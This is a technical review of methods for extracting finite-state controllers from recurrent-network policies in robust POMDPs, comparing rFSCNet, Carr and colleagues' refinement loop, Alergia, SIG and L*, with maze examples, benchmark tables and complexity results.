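The reply is less convincing about the pessimistic instance, because the loop trains the network and then extracts a new controller, rather than training the controller directly. Training on the controller's worst case helps if the network has the same weakness, or if the training happens to make the hidden states easier to cluster. In the maze with a reliable sign, neither happens, so more data from *p* = 0.2 won't give the controller the better clusters it needs.

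A method that adjusts the controller directly doesn't have this problem. The policy-gradient algorithm for hidden-model POMDPs, which Hudák and colleagues use as a baseline, repeatedly changes the controller's parameters to improve its performance in its current worst case. There is no separate network, so the algorithm corrects the same policy that failed.

Deciding what to correct was already difficult before rFSCNet. In their 2020 method, Carr and colleagues test an extracted controller against a formal requirement, such as reaching a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. If the controller fails, they use the model checker's results to identify critical combinations of memory node and state. They can then retrain the network on simulations that start from those states.

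In a small POMDP where three states look the same, a controller with one node that always goes up reaches the goal with a probability of only 1/3. A controller with two nodes can use its memory to alternate between up and down, and it meets the requirement. If a network already alternates but the extraction merges its two memory states into one node, the extracted controller would fail the check. The critical states would then look like places where the network needs more training, although it already acts correctly there.

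Carr and colleagues recognize that a failed check can mean either that the controller has too few nodes or that the network needs more training. Before choosing a remedy, their algorithm examines how random the controller's actions are at the critical states. rFSCNet has no comparable step and responds to every worst case by training the network on a new environment.

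## How can extraction errors be detected and reduced?

When an extracted controller fails its formal check, Carr and colleagues have to choose between adding nodes and retraining the network. They choose by measuring how random the controller's actions are. For each critical pair of memory node and state, they compute the entropy of the controller's action distribution μ:

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_{a} \mu(a) \log_{|A|} \mu(a)$$

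The entropy's logarithm uses the number of actions as its base, so the entropy runs from 0, when one action is certain, to 1, when all actions are equally likely. Carr and colleagues average it over the critical pairs and compare the average with a threshold, which is 0.5 in their worked example.

If the average is above the threshold, they conclude that the network is guessing in situations its training data didn't cover, and they retrain it. If the average is below the threshold, they add a unit to the QBN so the controller can copy the network more precisely. One passage in their 2020 version swaps the two remedies, but that version's introduction and the 2021 version agree on the rule given here.

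In the small example with three states that look the same, the one-node controller always goes up, so its entropy is 0. Applying the rule means adding memory, which is the right remedy there.

The rule can also lead to the wrong remedy, because merging hidden states can make a controller's actions look random. In the maze, one faulty clustering averaged the vectors for the two signs, and the controller turned up or down with probability ½ each. The maze has three actions, so the entropy at the junction is log₃ 2, or about 0.63. If the junction states are the critical ones, the rule leads to retraining, even though the network already turns correctly and the clustering caused the error.

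Measurements by Carr and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. With plenty of training data, controllers with more nodes had lower entropy, so some of the randomness in the smaller ones came from having too few nodes. With little data, the larger controllers tended to be more random than the smaller ones.

The retraining is more targeted than just collecting more data. Because the agent must use the same action distribution in states it can't tell apart, Carr and colleagues solve a linear program for each critical observation. This finds the distribution that gives the best chance of success from the worst state with that observation. They then start simulations in the critical states and follow the adjusted policy.

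### What the refinement loop achieved

Carr and colleagues ran the loop for ten iterations in every experiment. In one of their problems, Navigation, an agent must reach a target on a grid without hitting a moving obstacle. PRISM-POMDP, a conventional tool, guaranteed a success probability of 0.93 on a four-by-four grid but ran out of memory on a five-by-five one. The extracted controllers reached 0.92 and 0.95 on these grids, and 0.97 on a thirty-by-thirty grid, for which the training data came from a smaller grid.

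On the five-by-five grid, the whole procedure took 312 seconds. Training the network took 66% of that time, extraction 26% and verification less than 1%, although extraction and verification take a larger share on bigger models. At this size, checking a controller takes very little time compared with retraining the network.

Adding nodes helped, but on most problems the improvement levelled off between six and eight nodes. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of optimal benchmark values, but on one of their mazes the extracted controller has an expected cost of 13.29, about 10% higher than the 12.04 achieved by a conventional solver.

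The weakest results came from RockSample, where a rover must find out which rocks are worth drilling. On one version, the extracted controller earned 15.00 and the conventional solver 19.23. More nodes or more data of the same kind could not close this gap, because the training data came from QMDP, which doesn't gather information, and so included no examples of checking a rock. Carr and colleagues had to force periodic checks, a fix they call far from optimal.

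None of these experiments compares the entropy rule with a simpler one, such as always trying more nodes first. The loop as a whole works on many problems, but it is unclear how much the rule contributes.

### Merging histories that lead to the same actions

Hudák and colleagues try to prevent errors when choosing the controller's nodes. Their framework, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, so the network doesn't learn the weaknesses of a QMDP supervisor. They then extract a controller in one of two ways. Both treat the network as a black box, using just over a million steps of observations and actions but no hidden vectors, so they don't depend on the distances between those vectors that caused k-means to make errors in the maze.

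One of the two methods is Alergia, an automata-learning algorithm from the 1990s. It works in three stages:

1. Arrange the recorded runs in a prefix tree. Runs that begin with the same observations and actions share a path from the root and separate where they first differ, so each node of the tree stands for one history.
2. Merge compatible nodes. Two nodes are compatible if the network's later actions look statistically alike after both histories, given the same further observations. The comparison continues recursively down both subtrees.
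3. Estimate the probabilities of actions and memory updates from the counts in the merged nodes.

In the maze, the tree has one branch for each sign. The network walks forward in every corridor cell on both branches, but at the junction it turns up on one and down on the other. The recursive comparison finds this difference at the junction, so the branches stay separate back to the sign. Within a branch, the corridor cells merge because nothing in the network's behavior distinguishes them. The result is the correct two-node controller, even if the network stores the sign as a tiny difference between two vectors.

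Hudák and colleagues make the comparison with a chi-squared test, which measures how surprising the difference between two sets of counts would be if both came from the same distribution. They chose it over the more common Hoeffding bounds because it separates nodes better, although the resulting controllers are slightly larger and take longer to verify.

If the network chooses to turn up 55% of the time after one history and 45% of the time after another, Alergia's statistical test needs about 190 visits to each before it is likely to distinguish them at the common 5% significance level. With much less data, Alergia usually merges the two nodes. It is therefore also error-prone in rare situations, though here the cause is too little data rather than a small weight in an average error.

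Unlike clustering, Alergia is guaranteed to converge to a controller with the same structure as the finite-state controller underlying the network, if one exists, as the amount of data grows without limit. Whether one exists is the point at issue between Kolen's argument and Casey's theorem. The network whose memory of the sign fades by a tenth at every step has no such controller, because each extra step in the corridor slightly changes its action probabilities at the junction. With more data, Alergia would keep detecting new differences, and the extracted controller would keep growing.

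### A network whose memory is a node

Alergia's user cannot easily control how many nodes it produces, and Hudák and colleagues note that automata learning typically struggles with large action and observation spaces. They therefore developed a second method, the self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network (SIG). This is another recurrent network, trained to imitate the first, whose memory is designed to hold one of a fixed number of nodes. It is meant to cure three faults of the QBN:

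| Fault of the QBN | Remedy in SIG |
|---|---|
| Each extra three-valued unit triples the number of possible nodes | The user sets the number of nodes directly |
| The next node is always the same for a given node and observation | The network computes a probability for each possible next node |
| The straight-through estimator gives biased gradients | A smooth approximation to random choice has gradients of its own |

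The smooth approximation works as follows. At each step, the network computes a score *pᵢ* for every node *i*. To choose a node with the probabilities that softmax would give, it is enough to add independent random noise *gᵢ* from a standard Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the node with the highest total. But picking the highest total is like rounding: a small change in a score usually changes nothing. During training, SIG therefore uses

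$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p + g}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ is called the temperature. If two nodes have totals of 1.0 and 0.5, *y* is about (0.62, 0.38) at a temperature of 1 and (0.99, 0.01) at 0.1. Hudák and colleagues lower the temperature as training proceeds, so the memory starts as a blend of nodes and ends close to a single one.

This still leaves some approximation, because the gradients are correct for the blended memory, while the finished controller has to be in exactly one node. The mismatch shrinks as the temperature is lowered, but it disappears only in the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

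SIG's training loss compares its action probabilities with the actions the original network took. Like the loss in rFSCNet's end-to-end option, it penalizes forgetting the sign, but SIG learns from a network that already performs well. Hudák and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning directly with SIG's discrete memory, and found that exploration was worse and learning was much slower.

Two design choices make SIG less likely to waste its few nodes. It has more and larger layers than the original network, so it can represent complicated reactions to the current observation without using memory. Training also uses dropout, which randomly switches off 20% of the recurrent connections' signals, so that the network does not rely too heavily on memory.

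Hudák and colleagues fill in the controller's tables by running SIG once for every combination of node and observation, much as Galesloot and colleagues do with their network. The memory they feed in is a pure node, which is close to what SIG receives at the end of training, whereas a k-means center can differ from what the network was trained on. SIG is not guaranteed to converge, and the table entry for a combination that never appeared in the data is still a guess.

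### How much value extraction loses

Hudák and colleagues tested both methods on seven POMDPs and compared the results with Saynt's. Each approach had about 30 minutes. The figures for the networks and the extracted controllers are averages over ten runs that leave out the highest and lowest quarters, and higher values are better throughout:

| Model | Saynt | Network, simulated | Alergia (average nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
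|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

On the five larger models, both kinds of controller beat Saynt. SIG did clearly better than Alergia on rocks-16 and the two network models, while the differences elsewhere were small. Alergia's larger controllers also took up to six times as long to verify.

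On rocks-16, SIG's controller trailed Saynt by 11.79 points, but the network itself already trailed by 11.26. The maze is a better example of extraction error. There the network outperformed Saynt, but the controllers extracted by both methods did not differ significantly from Saynt.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the controller copies a slightly different policy from the one in the "simulated" column. In these models, some actions are illegal in some states. The simulator replaces an illegal choice with a random legal one, but for extraction Hudák and colleagues sampled from a version of the policy with the illegal actions removed. They report that this slightly affected performance and made extraction more stable.

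The results also compare only values. A three-node controller can evidently earn about as much reward as the network on these models, but it may not take the same actions or do equally well in a different environment.

### Extraction against direct optimization

The robust experiments use seven hidden-model POMDPs, each a finite family of environments. They compare extraction with RFPG, the policy-gradient algorithm from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. RFPG adjusts its controller directly, so it can't make extraction errors. The comparison therefore tests whether training a network first is worth the errors that extraction adds.

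Hudák and colleagues gave each method one hour and ten runs. These are the average robust values, again without the top and bottom quarters:

| Family | States | Members | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
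| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

RFPG did best on the two smallest models, rover and obstacles-8-5. On avoid, Lexpop had better averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for the Alergia version. RFPG's best single run there (−139.84) was slightly better than the best run of either Lexpop version.

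The most lopsided results need careful interpretation. RFPG computes its gradient over the complete state space, which was so slow on drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles that it couldn't finish one iteration. Hudák and colleagues therefore limited its controllers to one node on these two families, which left them without memory. The results show that RFPG could not handle the models within an hour, but not how Lexpop would compare with an RFPG controller that has a few nodes and enough time. On avoid-large, where RFPG wasn't reduced to one node, Lexpop still won by a wide margin.

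The choice of extraction method mattered most on moving_obstacles, where SIG's average cost was just over half of Alergia's. One reason is that SIG updates the same imitating network each round, whereas Alergia starts over. The two versions may also have trained on different members of the family.

### Where the gap comes from

On avoid-large, the gap between the network's value and the controller's robust value grew as the network improved. To find out why, Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete layers from SIG so that it passed its continuous memory directly to the next step. This version performed about as well as the original network. They conclude that the memory limit caused the gap, rather than the training process.

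The experiment rules out some explanations, such as too little data or an imitating network that is too small to represent the actions. The result is also consistent with the controllers' size, since on avoid-large they used an average of 8.8 of the ten permitted nodes. However, removing the discrete layers both lifts the limit on memory and removes the difficulty of training through a discrete choice. Perhaps no ten-node controller can match the network, or perhaps a good one exists and SIG didn't find it. Repeating the extraction with 20 and 50 nodes would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap closed steadily as the limit rose, that would point to the number of nodes as the cause.

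The plotted gap reflects both extraction error and a difference in how the network and the controller are evaluated. Hudák and colleagues measure the network's value by simulating it on the family members in its training buffer, but the controller's robust value is its worst result over the whole family, so even a perfect copy would show a gap. For example, the maze network that always follows the sign has a cost of 6 when the goal is on the right with probability 0.2 and 9 when that probability is 0.8. Its average over the two environments is 7.5, while an exact copy has a robust value of 9, which gives a gap of 1.5 without any extraction error.

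For a problem with rewards, the gap splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar J^{\text{network}}_{B} - \min_{i} J^{\text{controller}}_{i}}_{\text{plotted gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{\bar J^{\text{network}}_{B} - \bar J^{\text{controller}}_{B}}_{\text{extraction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar J^{\text{controller}}_{B} - \min_{i} J^{\text{controller}}_{i}}_{\text{average against worst case}}$$

Here *B* is the training buffer, a bar denotes an average over its members, and *i* runs over the whole family. The middle term compares the two policies on the same environments, so it is the term to check for extraction errors. This split is possible because Hudák and colleagues also plot the extracted controller's simulated value on the training members.

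The same problem affects the large gap that random selection left on drone-2-6-1. A network trained on random members is also tested on those members, many of which may be easy, while its controller is scored on the worst of 3,200. The gap could therefore be large even if extraction were equally faithful under both selection methods. The controllers' robust values also favored worst-case selection, and they don't have this problem because both controllers are scored on the same 3,200 members.

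The buffer that protects Lexpop from a badly chosen worst case gives more weight to recent environments. Lexpop runs 256 simulations in parallel, and each environment gets 0.4 times as many as the one added after it. The newest gets about 154, the one before it 61, and one that is five additions old only about two. In the earlier example with an 80% reliable sign, suppose the buffer alternates between *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8, with 0.2 the newest. The misleading environment then makes up about 71% of the data, and following the sign is still the best policy.

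### Learning by asking the network

The extraction methods described so far all work from recorded runs, so they can't distinguish two histories if no difference between them appears in those runs. But a network will compute an output for any sequence, so query-based learning can test sequences that were never recorded.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies Angluin's L\* algorithm to networks that accept or reject strings. L\* learns a finite automaton from two kinds of queries. A membership query returns the label of one string, which only requires running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ.

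Equivalence queries are hard to answer because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answer them with a second, rough model of the network, made by dividing the space of its hidden vectors into finitely many regions. They search for a string on which the rough model and the proposed automaton disagree, then run the network on it. If the automaton was wrong, L\* uses the string as a counterexample and adds states. If the rough model was wrong, they divide its regions more finely. They report extracting accurate automata even from networks whose state vectors are large and must be finely distinguished.

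In the maze, this approach could start with one node and compare what the network does after "sign up, corridor, junction" and after "sign down, corridor, junction". The network acts differently in the two cases, which proves that one node is too few. This kind of extraction adds a node only when it finds two histories that the network treats differently.

Using L\* to learn a controller, rather than an automaton that accepts strings, creates two difficulties. The number of queries grows with the number of observations, because L\* has to work out where each observation leads from each node. For a nine-node controller on Avoid, each of the 62,712 combinations of node and observation may need several queries. A policy's action probabilities also vary continuously. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.981 after one history and 0.979 after another, an exact learner would treat the histories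 as different and could keep adding nodes forever, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

L\* may also query the network on sequences that can't occur in the environment, such as two junctions in a row. Any nodes it adds to reproduce the network's behavior on these sequences are useless. The POMDP model could be used to filter out such queries, but this would require checking every query.

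### Checks on an extracted controller

A planner who has both the network and the controller can run several checks that need little computation. The simplest is to give both policies the same histories and count how often they choose the same action. The agreement rate can be misleading. In the original maze, each episode has five decisions. A controller that does not retain the information from the sign agrees with the network on the first four and on the final turn half the time. Its agreement rate is 90%, but its expected cost is twice the network's. In the slippery corridor, which takes 30 steps on average, the agreement rate would be above 98%.

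The disagreements therefore need to be weighted by their consequences, and the controller's calculated values *V* make this possible. Define *Q*(*s*, *n*, *a*) as the expected cost of taking action *a* once, in state *s* and node *n*, and following the controller afterwards. A standard identity for comparing two policies then gives

$$J^{\text{network}}_{T} - J^{\text{controller}}_{T} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Big( \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \text{history}_t)\, Q(s_t, n_t, a) \;-\; V(s_t, n_t) \Big)\right]$$

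The expectation is over runs of the network in the environment *T*, π is the network's policy, and *nₜ* is the node that the controller would be in after the same observations. *V* and *Q* must be the controller's values in that same environment. Steps where the two policies have the same action probabilities contribute nothing. In the maze, the forgetful controller's value at the junction is 6 and the network's correct turn has a cost of 1, so this single step contributes −5, the entire difference between 5 and 10. Sorting the contributions by node and observation would show the planner where the controller needs another node.

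The histories should come from more than one source. Runs of the network can miss situations that only the controller reaches, and runs in the training environment can miss situations that are common in the worst case.

Another check is to compare the controller's value with the network's in the same environment. The controller's value is exact, but the network's is estimated from sampled runs. If a network reaches its target in about 60% of runs, 512 runs give a standard error of about 0.022, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be noise. Hudák and colleagues usually collect over two thousand episodes, which halves the standard error. They also count runs that hit the step limit as failures, which can make the network look worse than it is.

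The most useful environment for this comparison is the pessimistic instance, because copying errors help to select it. Galesloot and colleagues already simulate the supervision policy 256 times in each new instance, so simulating the network as often would add little to the cost of a round. The planner can then read the result as follows:

| Network's cost in the pessimistic instance | Likely explanation | Example | Next step |
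|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the controller's | The controller has a fault that the network doesn't | The controller forgets the sign: 6 against 26 | Extract again with more nodes or another method |
| Close to the controller's, and higher than in earlier instances | Both policies have the same weakness | The controller loses the sign in 10% of episodes, and both find *p* = 0.8 hardest: 9 against 9.5 | Train the network on this instance |
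| Far above the controller's | Extraction has left out a fault of the network | The network's memory fades on a slippery floor | Train the network, and don't use the controller's robust value to judge it |

This check could also replace the entropy rule of Carr and colleagues. For each critical pair of node and state, a planner can take hidden vectors from that node that the network had in that state, and continue the simulation from there with the network in control. If the network usually succeeds, the controller needs better nodes. If it usually fails, the network needs more training, however confident its actions look.

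A network that does well in one environment may still do badly in another. Its true cost in any allowed environment is a lower bound on its worst-case cost, so it makes sense to test it in every environment the loop has produced. With 50 rounds and 512 runs for each, this takes 25,600 runs. The highest of 50 noisy averages tends to be too high, so the planner should simulate the network again in the environment with the highest average and use only the new runs for the estimate.

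## What would an optimal extraction be, and can it be computed?

Tests like these can show that a controller is a bad copy, but not how far it is from the best controller that someone could have extracted. Galesloot and colleagues call optimal extraction an open problem. They don't define "optimal", which could mean at least four things:

- the smallest exact copy: the controller with the fewest nodes that has the same action probabilities as the network after every possible history;
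- the most faithful controller with at most *k* nodes: the one whose actions, or whose value, differ least from the network's;
- the best controller with at most *k* nodes: the one with the lowest robust value;
- the most informative controller with at most *k* nodes: the one whose pessimistic instance comes closest to the network's own worst case.

For the most informative controller, the quantity to minimize is the gap between the network's worst-case cost and its cost in the pessimistic instance T̂ that the controller selects:

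$$\sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} J^{\text{network}}_{T} \;-\; J^{\text{network}}_{\hat T}$$

The stated goal of rFSCNet is to find the best controller, which is defined without reference to the network. Hudák and colleagues justify Lexpop partly by observing that hard POMDPs often have a small controller that is close to optimal. That observation doesn't depend on anyone having trained a network.

### A network that dawdles

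The original maze can show how these goals conflict. Each step forward and each correct turn has a cost of 1, and a wrong turn has a cost of 11. Suppose the agent can also wait, at a cost of 1, and the network stores the sign but waits once before each of its four steps forward. Each wait also has a probability *w* of adding a further cost of 2, where *w* is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The network's expected cost is therefore 9 + 8*w*.

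| Controller | Nodes | Agreement with the network's actions | Expected cost | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 4 | 100% | 9 + 8*w* | 13 |
| Tracks the waiting, forgets the sign | 2 | 94% | 14 + 8*w* | 18 |
| Remembers the sign, never waits | 2 | 56% | 5 | 5 |
| Remembers the sign, waits with probability ½ | 2 | 56% | 9 + 8*w* | 13 |

The exact copy needs four nodes because it has to remember both the sign and whether it has just waited. No two-node controller with deterministic memory updates agrees with the network more often than the one that forgets the sign. That controller gets one decision wrong out of eighteen (nine for each sign), and only an exact copy gets none wrong. The controller that forgets the sign also has the highest cost in the table.

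The controller that never waits imitates the network poorly, but its cost is much lower than the network's. It is useless for choosing a training environment because *w* doesn't affect its cost, so the linear program might return *w* = 0.1, where the network does best.

The controller that waits at random has exactly the same expected cost as the network in every environment, so both have their worst case at *w* = 0.5, even though the controller matches barely half of the network's actions.

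A planner could therefore deploy one controller and use another to choose environments. rFSCNet uses the same controller for both.

### Networks with no exact copy

There may be no finite-state controller of any size that copies the network exactly. Suppose an agent hears a series of "left" and "right" signals, then must turn towards whichever it heard more often, or right if there is a tie. A network can store the difference between the two counts in a single number.

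A controller with *k* nodes can't do this. There are *k* + 1 histories consisting of between 0 and *k* "left" signals, so at least two of them, with lengths *i* < *j*, must leave the controller in the same node. After *i* further "right" signals, the agent should turn right in the first case, because the counts are tied, and left in the second. The controller is still in the same node in both cases, so it does the same thing and gets one of them wrong.

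Whether a recurrent network with limited numerical precision can count depends on its design. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) reviews earlier results on such networks. LSTMs, the type Bakker used, can simulate machines with counters, while gated recurrent units (GRUs), the type in rFSCNet, have only the power of finite automata.

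A GRU on a real computer therefore has an exact finite-state copy, but this is little help. If each of the sixteen numbers in rFSCNet's hidden vector takes 32 bits, there are 2⁵¹² possible vectors, or about 10¹⁵⁴. We can't tell from this count whether two of them or a trillion matter for the network's actions.

An exact copy is also a poor goal in the counting task. If an episode has a 10% chance of ending after each signal, only about 0.5% of episodes have more than 50 signals. A controller with 101 nodes can track every difference from −50 to 50, so it can make mistakes only in those episodes.

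### Which versions are known to be hard?

Several problems close to extraction are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Some of these hardness results matter much more to extraction than others.

Finding the best k-means clustering is NP-hard even for two clusters, if the number of dimensions isn't fixed. This applies to the clustering step in rFSCNet, but the main obstacle is that even the optimal clustering can merge the two signs.

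Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest automaton consistent with a given list of accepted and rejected strings. The problem is hard because the automaton may either accept or reject strings that aren't on the list. Recorded runs of a policy leave similar gaps, so Gold's result matters for methods that use only those runs, such as Alergia or the minimization that Koul and colleagues apply to their tables.

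The L\* algorithm avoids this difficulty by querying the network, and it needs a manageable number of queries to find the smallest automaton. But some of these are equivalence queries, and Marzouk and de la Higuera show that for some networks no algorithm can answer them.

Their networks are language models, which assign probabilities to strings, with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and unlimited precision. Such a network can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden units' values. The proof constructs a network whose probabilities match those of a one-state automaton while the simulated program runs, and differ if it ever stops. Checking whether the network and the automaton are equivalent would therefore require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

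The argument also works for policies. A network could walk forward until the program it simulates stops, then turn. It would match a one-node "always forward" controller only if the program runs forever. But the argument doesn't apply to networks with limited precision, because they can't store unlimited information in their digits.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove that checking equivalence only for strings up to a given length is EXP-hard. They measure the size of the problem by the number of digits in the length limit, so the time needed can grow exponentially with that number. A limit of 200 takes eight binary digits and a limit of a million takes twenty. Exponential growth in the number of digits can still be manageable. With only one possible observation, checking 200 steps just means running the network for 200 steps. For policies, the practical difficulty is that the number of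 histories multiplies with every new observation.

They also prove a result closer to practice, that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and an automaton differ by more than a set amount in the probability they assign to some string up to a given length. They argue that this also holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision, because the network in the proof doesn't use its memory. The difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, which encodes a logic puzzle by branching at random between its states. The proof doesn't cover rFSCNet's controllers, because their memory updates are deterministic, but Lexpop allows random updates.

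Deterministic updates also make it easy to compare two extracted controllers, such as those from successive rounds. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes that checking whether two automata are equivalent takes polynomial time if they are deterministic but is PSPACE-complete if they are nondeterministic, and PSPACE-complete problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones.

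### The best controller with a fixed number of nodes

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the lowest-cost controller is NP-hard when controllers can act at random, costs are discounted and there is no time limit. The problem is still hard when the controller has a single node and no useful observations, so that it must draw its action from the same distribution at every step.

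The proof turns a graph into a planning problem. Each vertex is a state, and each action moves the agent to a particular vertex. The agent incurs a penalty if it stays where it is or moves to an adjacent vertex. The best policy therefore spreads its moves evenly over the largest set of vertices in which no two are adjacent. If that set has α vertices, the expected penalty is 1/α plus a known constant. Computing the lowest expected penalty therefore also gives α, which is NP-hard to compute.

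Finding the best deterministic one-node controller is trivial, because the planner can try each action. With more nodes, finding the best deterministic controller is NP-hard too, but a planner can check a proposed controller against a target cost by solving linear equations. Randomized controllers may not allow such a simple check, because the best probabilities can involve square roots. Vlassis and colleagues show that proving their problem is in NP would resolve long-standing questions about comparing sums of square roots.

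These results also apply to rFSCNet's setting. Discounting is equivalent to giving each episode a fixed chance of ending at every step, and an ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP whose intervals have zero width. So unless P = NP, no efficient extraction method can always find the controller with the lowest robust value.

This result is about the hardest cases, and a nine-node controller for one particular aircraft model may not be one of them. It also concerns exact optimization. Vlassis and colleagues leave open how hard it is to get close to the optimum with random controllers, which a planner would usually want to know.

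None of these results covers the most informative controller. Its definition includes the network's own worst case, which nobody can calculate, so a planner who happened to find this controller couldn't confirm that it was the most informative one.

### Merging hidden states by what happens next

Since distances between hidden vectors can be misleading, an alternative is to compare what the network will do from each vector. With *g* for the network's memory update and σ for its action probabilities, a behavioral distance could be defined as

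$$d(h,h') = \max_{z} \Big[ D\big(\sigma(g(h,z)),\, \sigma(g(h',z))\big) + \beta\, d\big(g(h,z),\, g(h',z)\big) \Big]$$

Here *D* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the network assigns to the same set of actions from the two vectors, and β is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the distance is zero, the network will have the same action probabilities from both vectors whatever it observes. Computer scientists call such vectors bisimilar, and merging them does not change the policy.

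In the maze, the vectors for the two signs are at least 1 apart by this measure, however close their numbers are, because the observation "junction" leads to opposite turns. Vectors that differ only in the irrelevant first number are 0 apart. Clustering by this distance would produce the correct two-node controller.

Calculating the distance exactly takes a lot of computation. On Avoid, which has 6,968 observations, looking just two steps ahead means checking about 48.6 million sequences for each vector. Most of these sequences can't occur, so a planner could use the POMDP model to sample likely ones, but it might miss a rare sequence that matters.

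Behavioral distance also preserves the network's flaws. For the dawdling network, it would separate vectors by whether the network has just waited, and an exact copy would still need four nodes.

*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses a criterion that depends on the environment instead of the network's behavior. It defines an information state as a summary of the history that is enough to calculate the expected reward and predict the summary's own next value. The belief is one example. Under the paper's other definition, the agent can update the summary step by step and use it to calculate the expected reward and predict the next observation.

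An approximate information state only has to do this with small errors. For a controller, the summary *m* would be the current node together with the current observation. The small errors are then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[C \mid \text{history}, a] - \hat c(m,a)\,\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad D\big(P(m' \mid \text{history}, a),\, \hat P(m' \mid m, a)\big) \le \delta$$

where *ĉ* and *P̂* are the cost and the next summary predicted from *m* alone, and *D* again measures the largest difference in the probability of any event. A planner can now solve the small problem defined by *ĉ* and *P̂*. Let *S* be the difference between the highest and lowest values in its solution, and let γ be the discount factor.

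Each step adds an error of at most ε from the cost and γδ*S* from the prediction, and passes on the error from later steps multiplied by γ. The total error α in the estimated value therefore satisfies

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta S + \gamma\,\alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta S}{1-\gamma}$$

The resulting policy's value is within 2α of the optimum, since the same error can arise once in estimating the optimal value and once in estimating the policy's own value.

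This bound can be very loose. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, values lie between 0 and 20. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound on the loss is 8, or 40% of the range.

It also rests on assumptions that rFSCNet doesn't meet. The errors must be small after every history, not just on average over simulated ones. The planner must choose new actions by solving the small problem, whereas rFSCNet copies the network's actions. And rFSCNet's benchmarks have no discounting, so dividing by 1 − γ isn't possible. With a limit of *H* steps instead, α grows to *H*(ε + δ*S*).

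A controller can even be optimal and fail the test badly. The original two-node controller stores only the sign, so it can't tell the corridor cells apart. A step forward always leads to the junction from the last cell but never from the first, so any single probability the controller's summary assigns to "junction" is off by at least ½ in one of these cells. The agent can walk down the corridor without predicting when it will end, so a small δ is enough for good control but isn't necessary.

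### Does the bound survive an uncertain environment?

For copying a policy, a bound carries over to the robust case easily. Suppose that, after every history, the action probabilities of the network and the controller differ by at most ζ, again measured by *D*. If an episode lasts at most *H* steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|\, J^{\text{network}}_{T} - J^{\text{controller}}_{T} \,\big| \;\le\; \zeta\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

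This holds because a difference in actions at one step can change the cost by at most the number of steps that remain. The condition on ζ doesn't involve the transition probabilities, so the bound applies to every environment in the uncertainty set, including the worst case. But with 200 steps and ζ = 0.001, the bound allows a cost difference of about 20, a tenth of the maximum cost. If the controller forgets a sign, ζ is at least ½ at the junction and the bound is uninformative.

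The bound for approximate information states is harder to extend, because a history no longer determines a single prediction. Suppose a step forward on the slippery floor succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The agent has entered the corridor, tried to step forward twice more, and still sees "corridor". It reaches the junction on the next attempt only if all three attempts succeed, which has a probability of 0.125 if each step succeeds with probability 0.5, and 0.512 if each succeeds with probability 0.8. Any single prediction is off by at least 0.19 in one of these two environments, and adding nodes can't reduce that error, because it remains even if the agent remembers its complete history.

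A natural remedy is to predict a set of possibilities. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) does this for systems whose disturbances have known bounds but unknown probabilities. Its summary must predict the highest possible next cost to within ε, and the set of its own possible next values to within a Hausdorff distance of δ. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Small differences between summaries also mustn't grow by more than a fixed factor in one step.

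Planning with such a summary provably has a bounded loss if all the quantities are bounded and the cost and observation functions don't change too abruptly. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) derives similar bounds for problems without a time limit.

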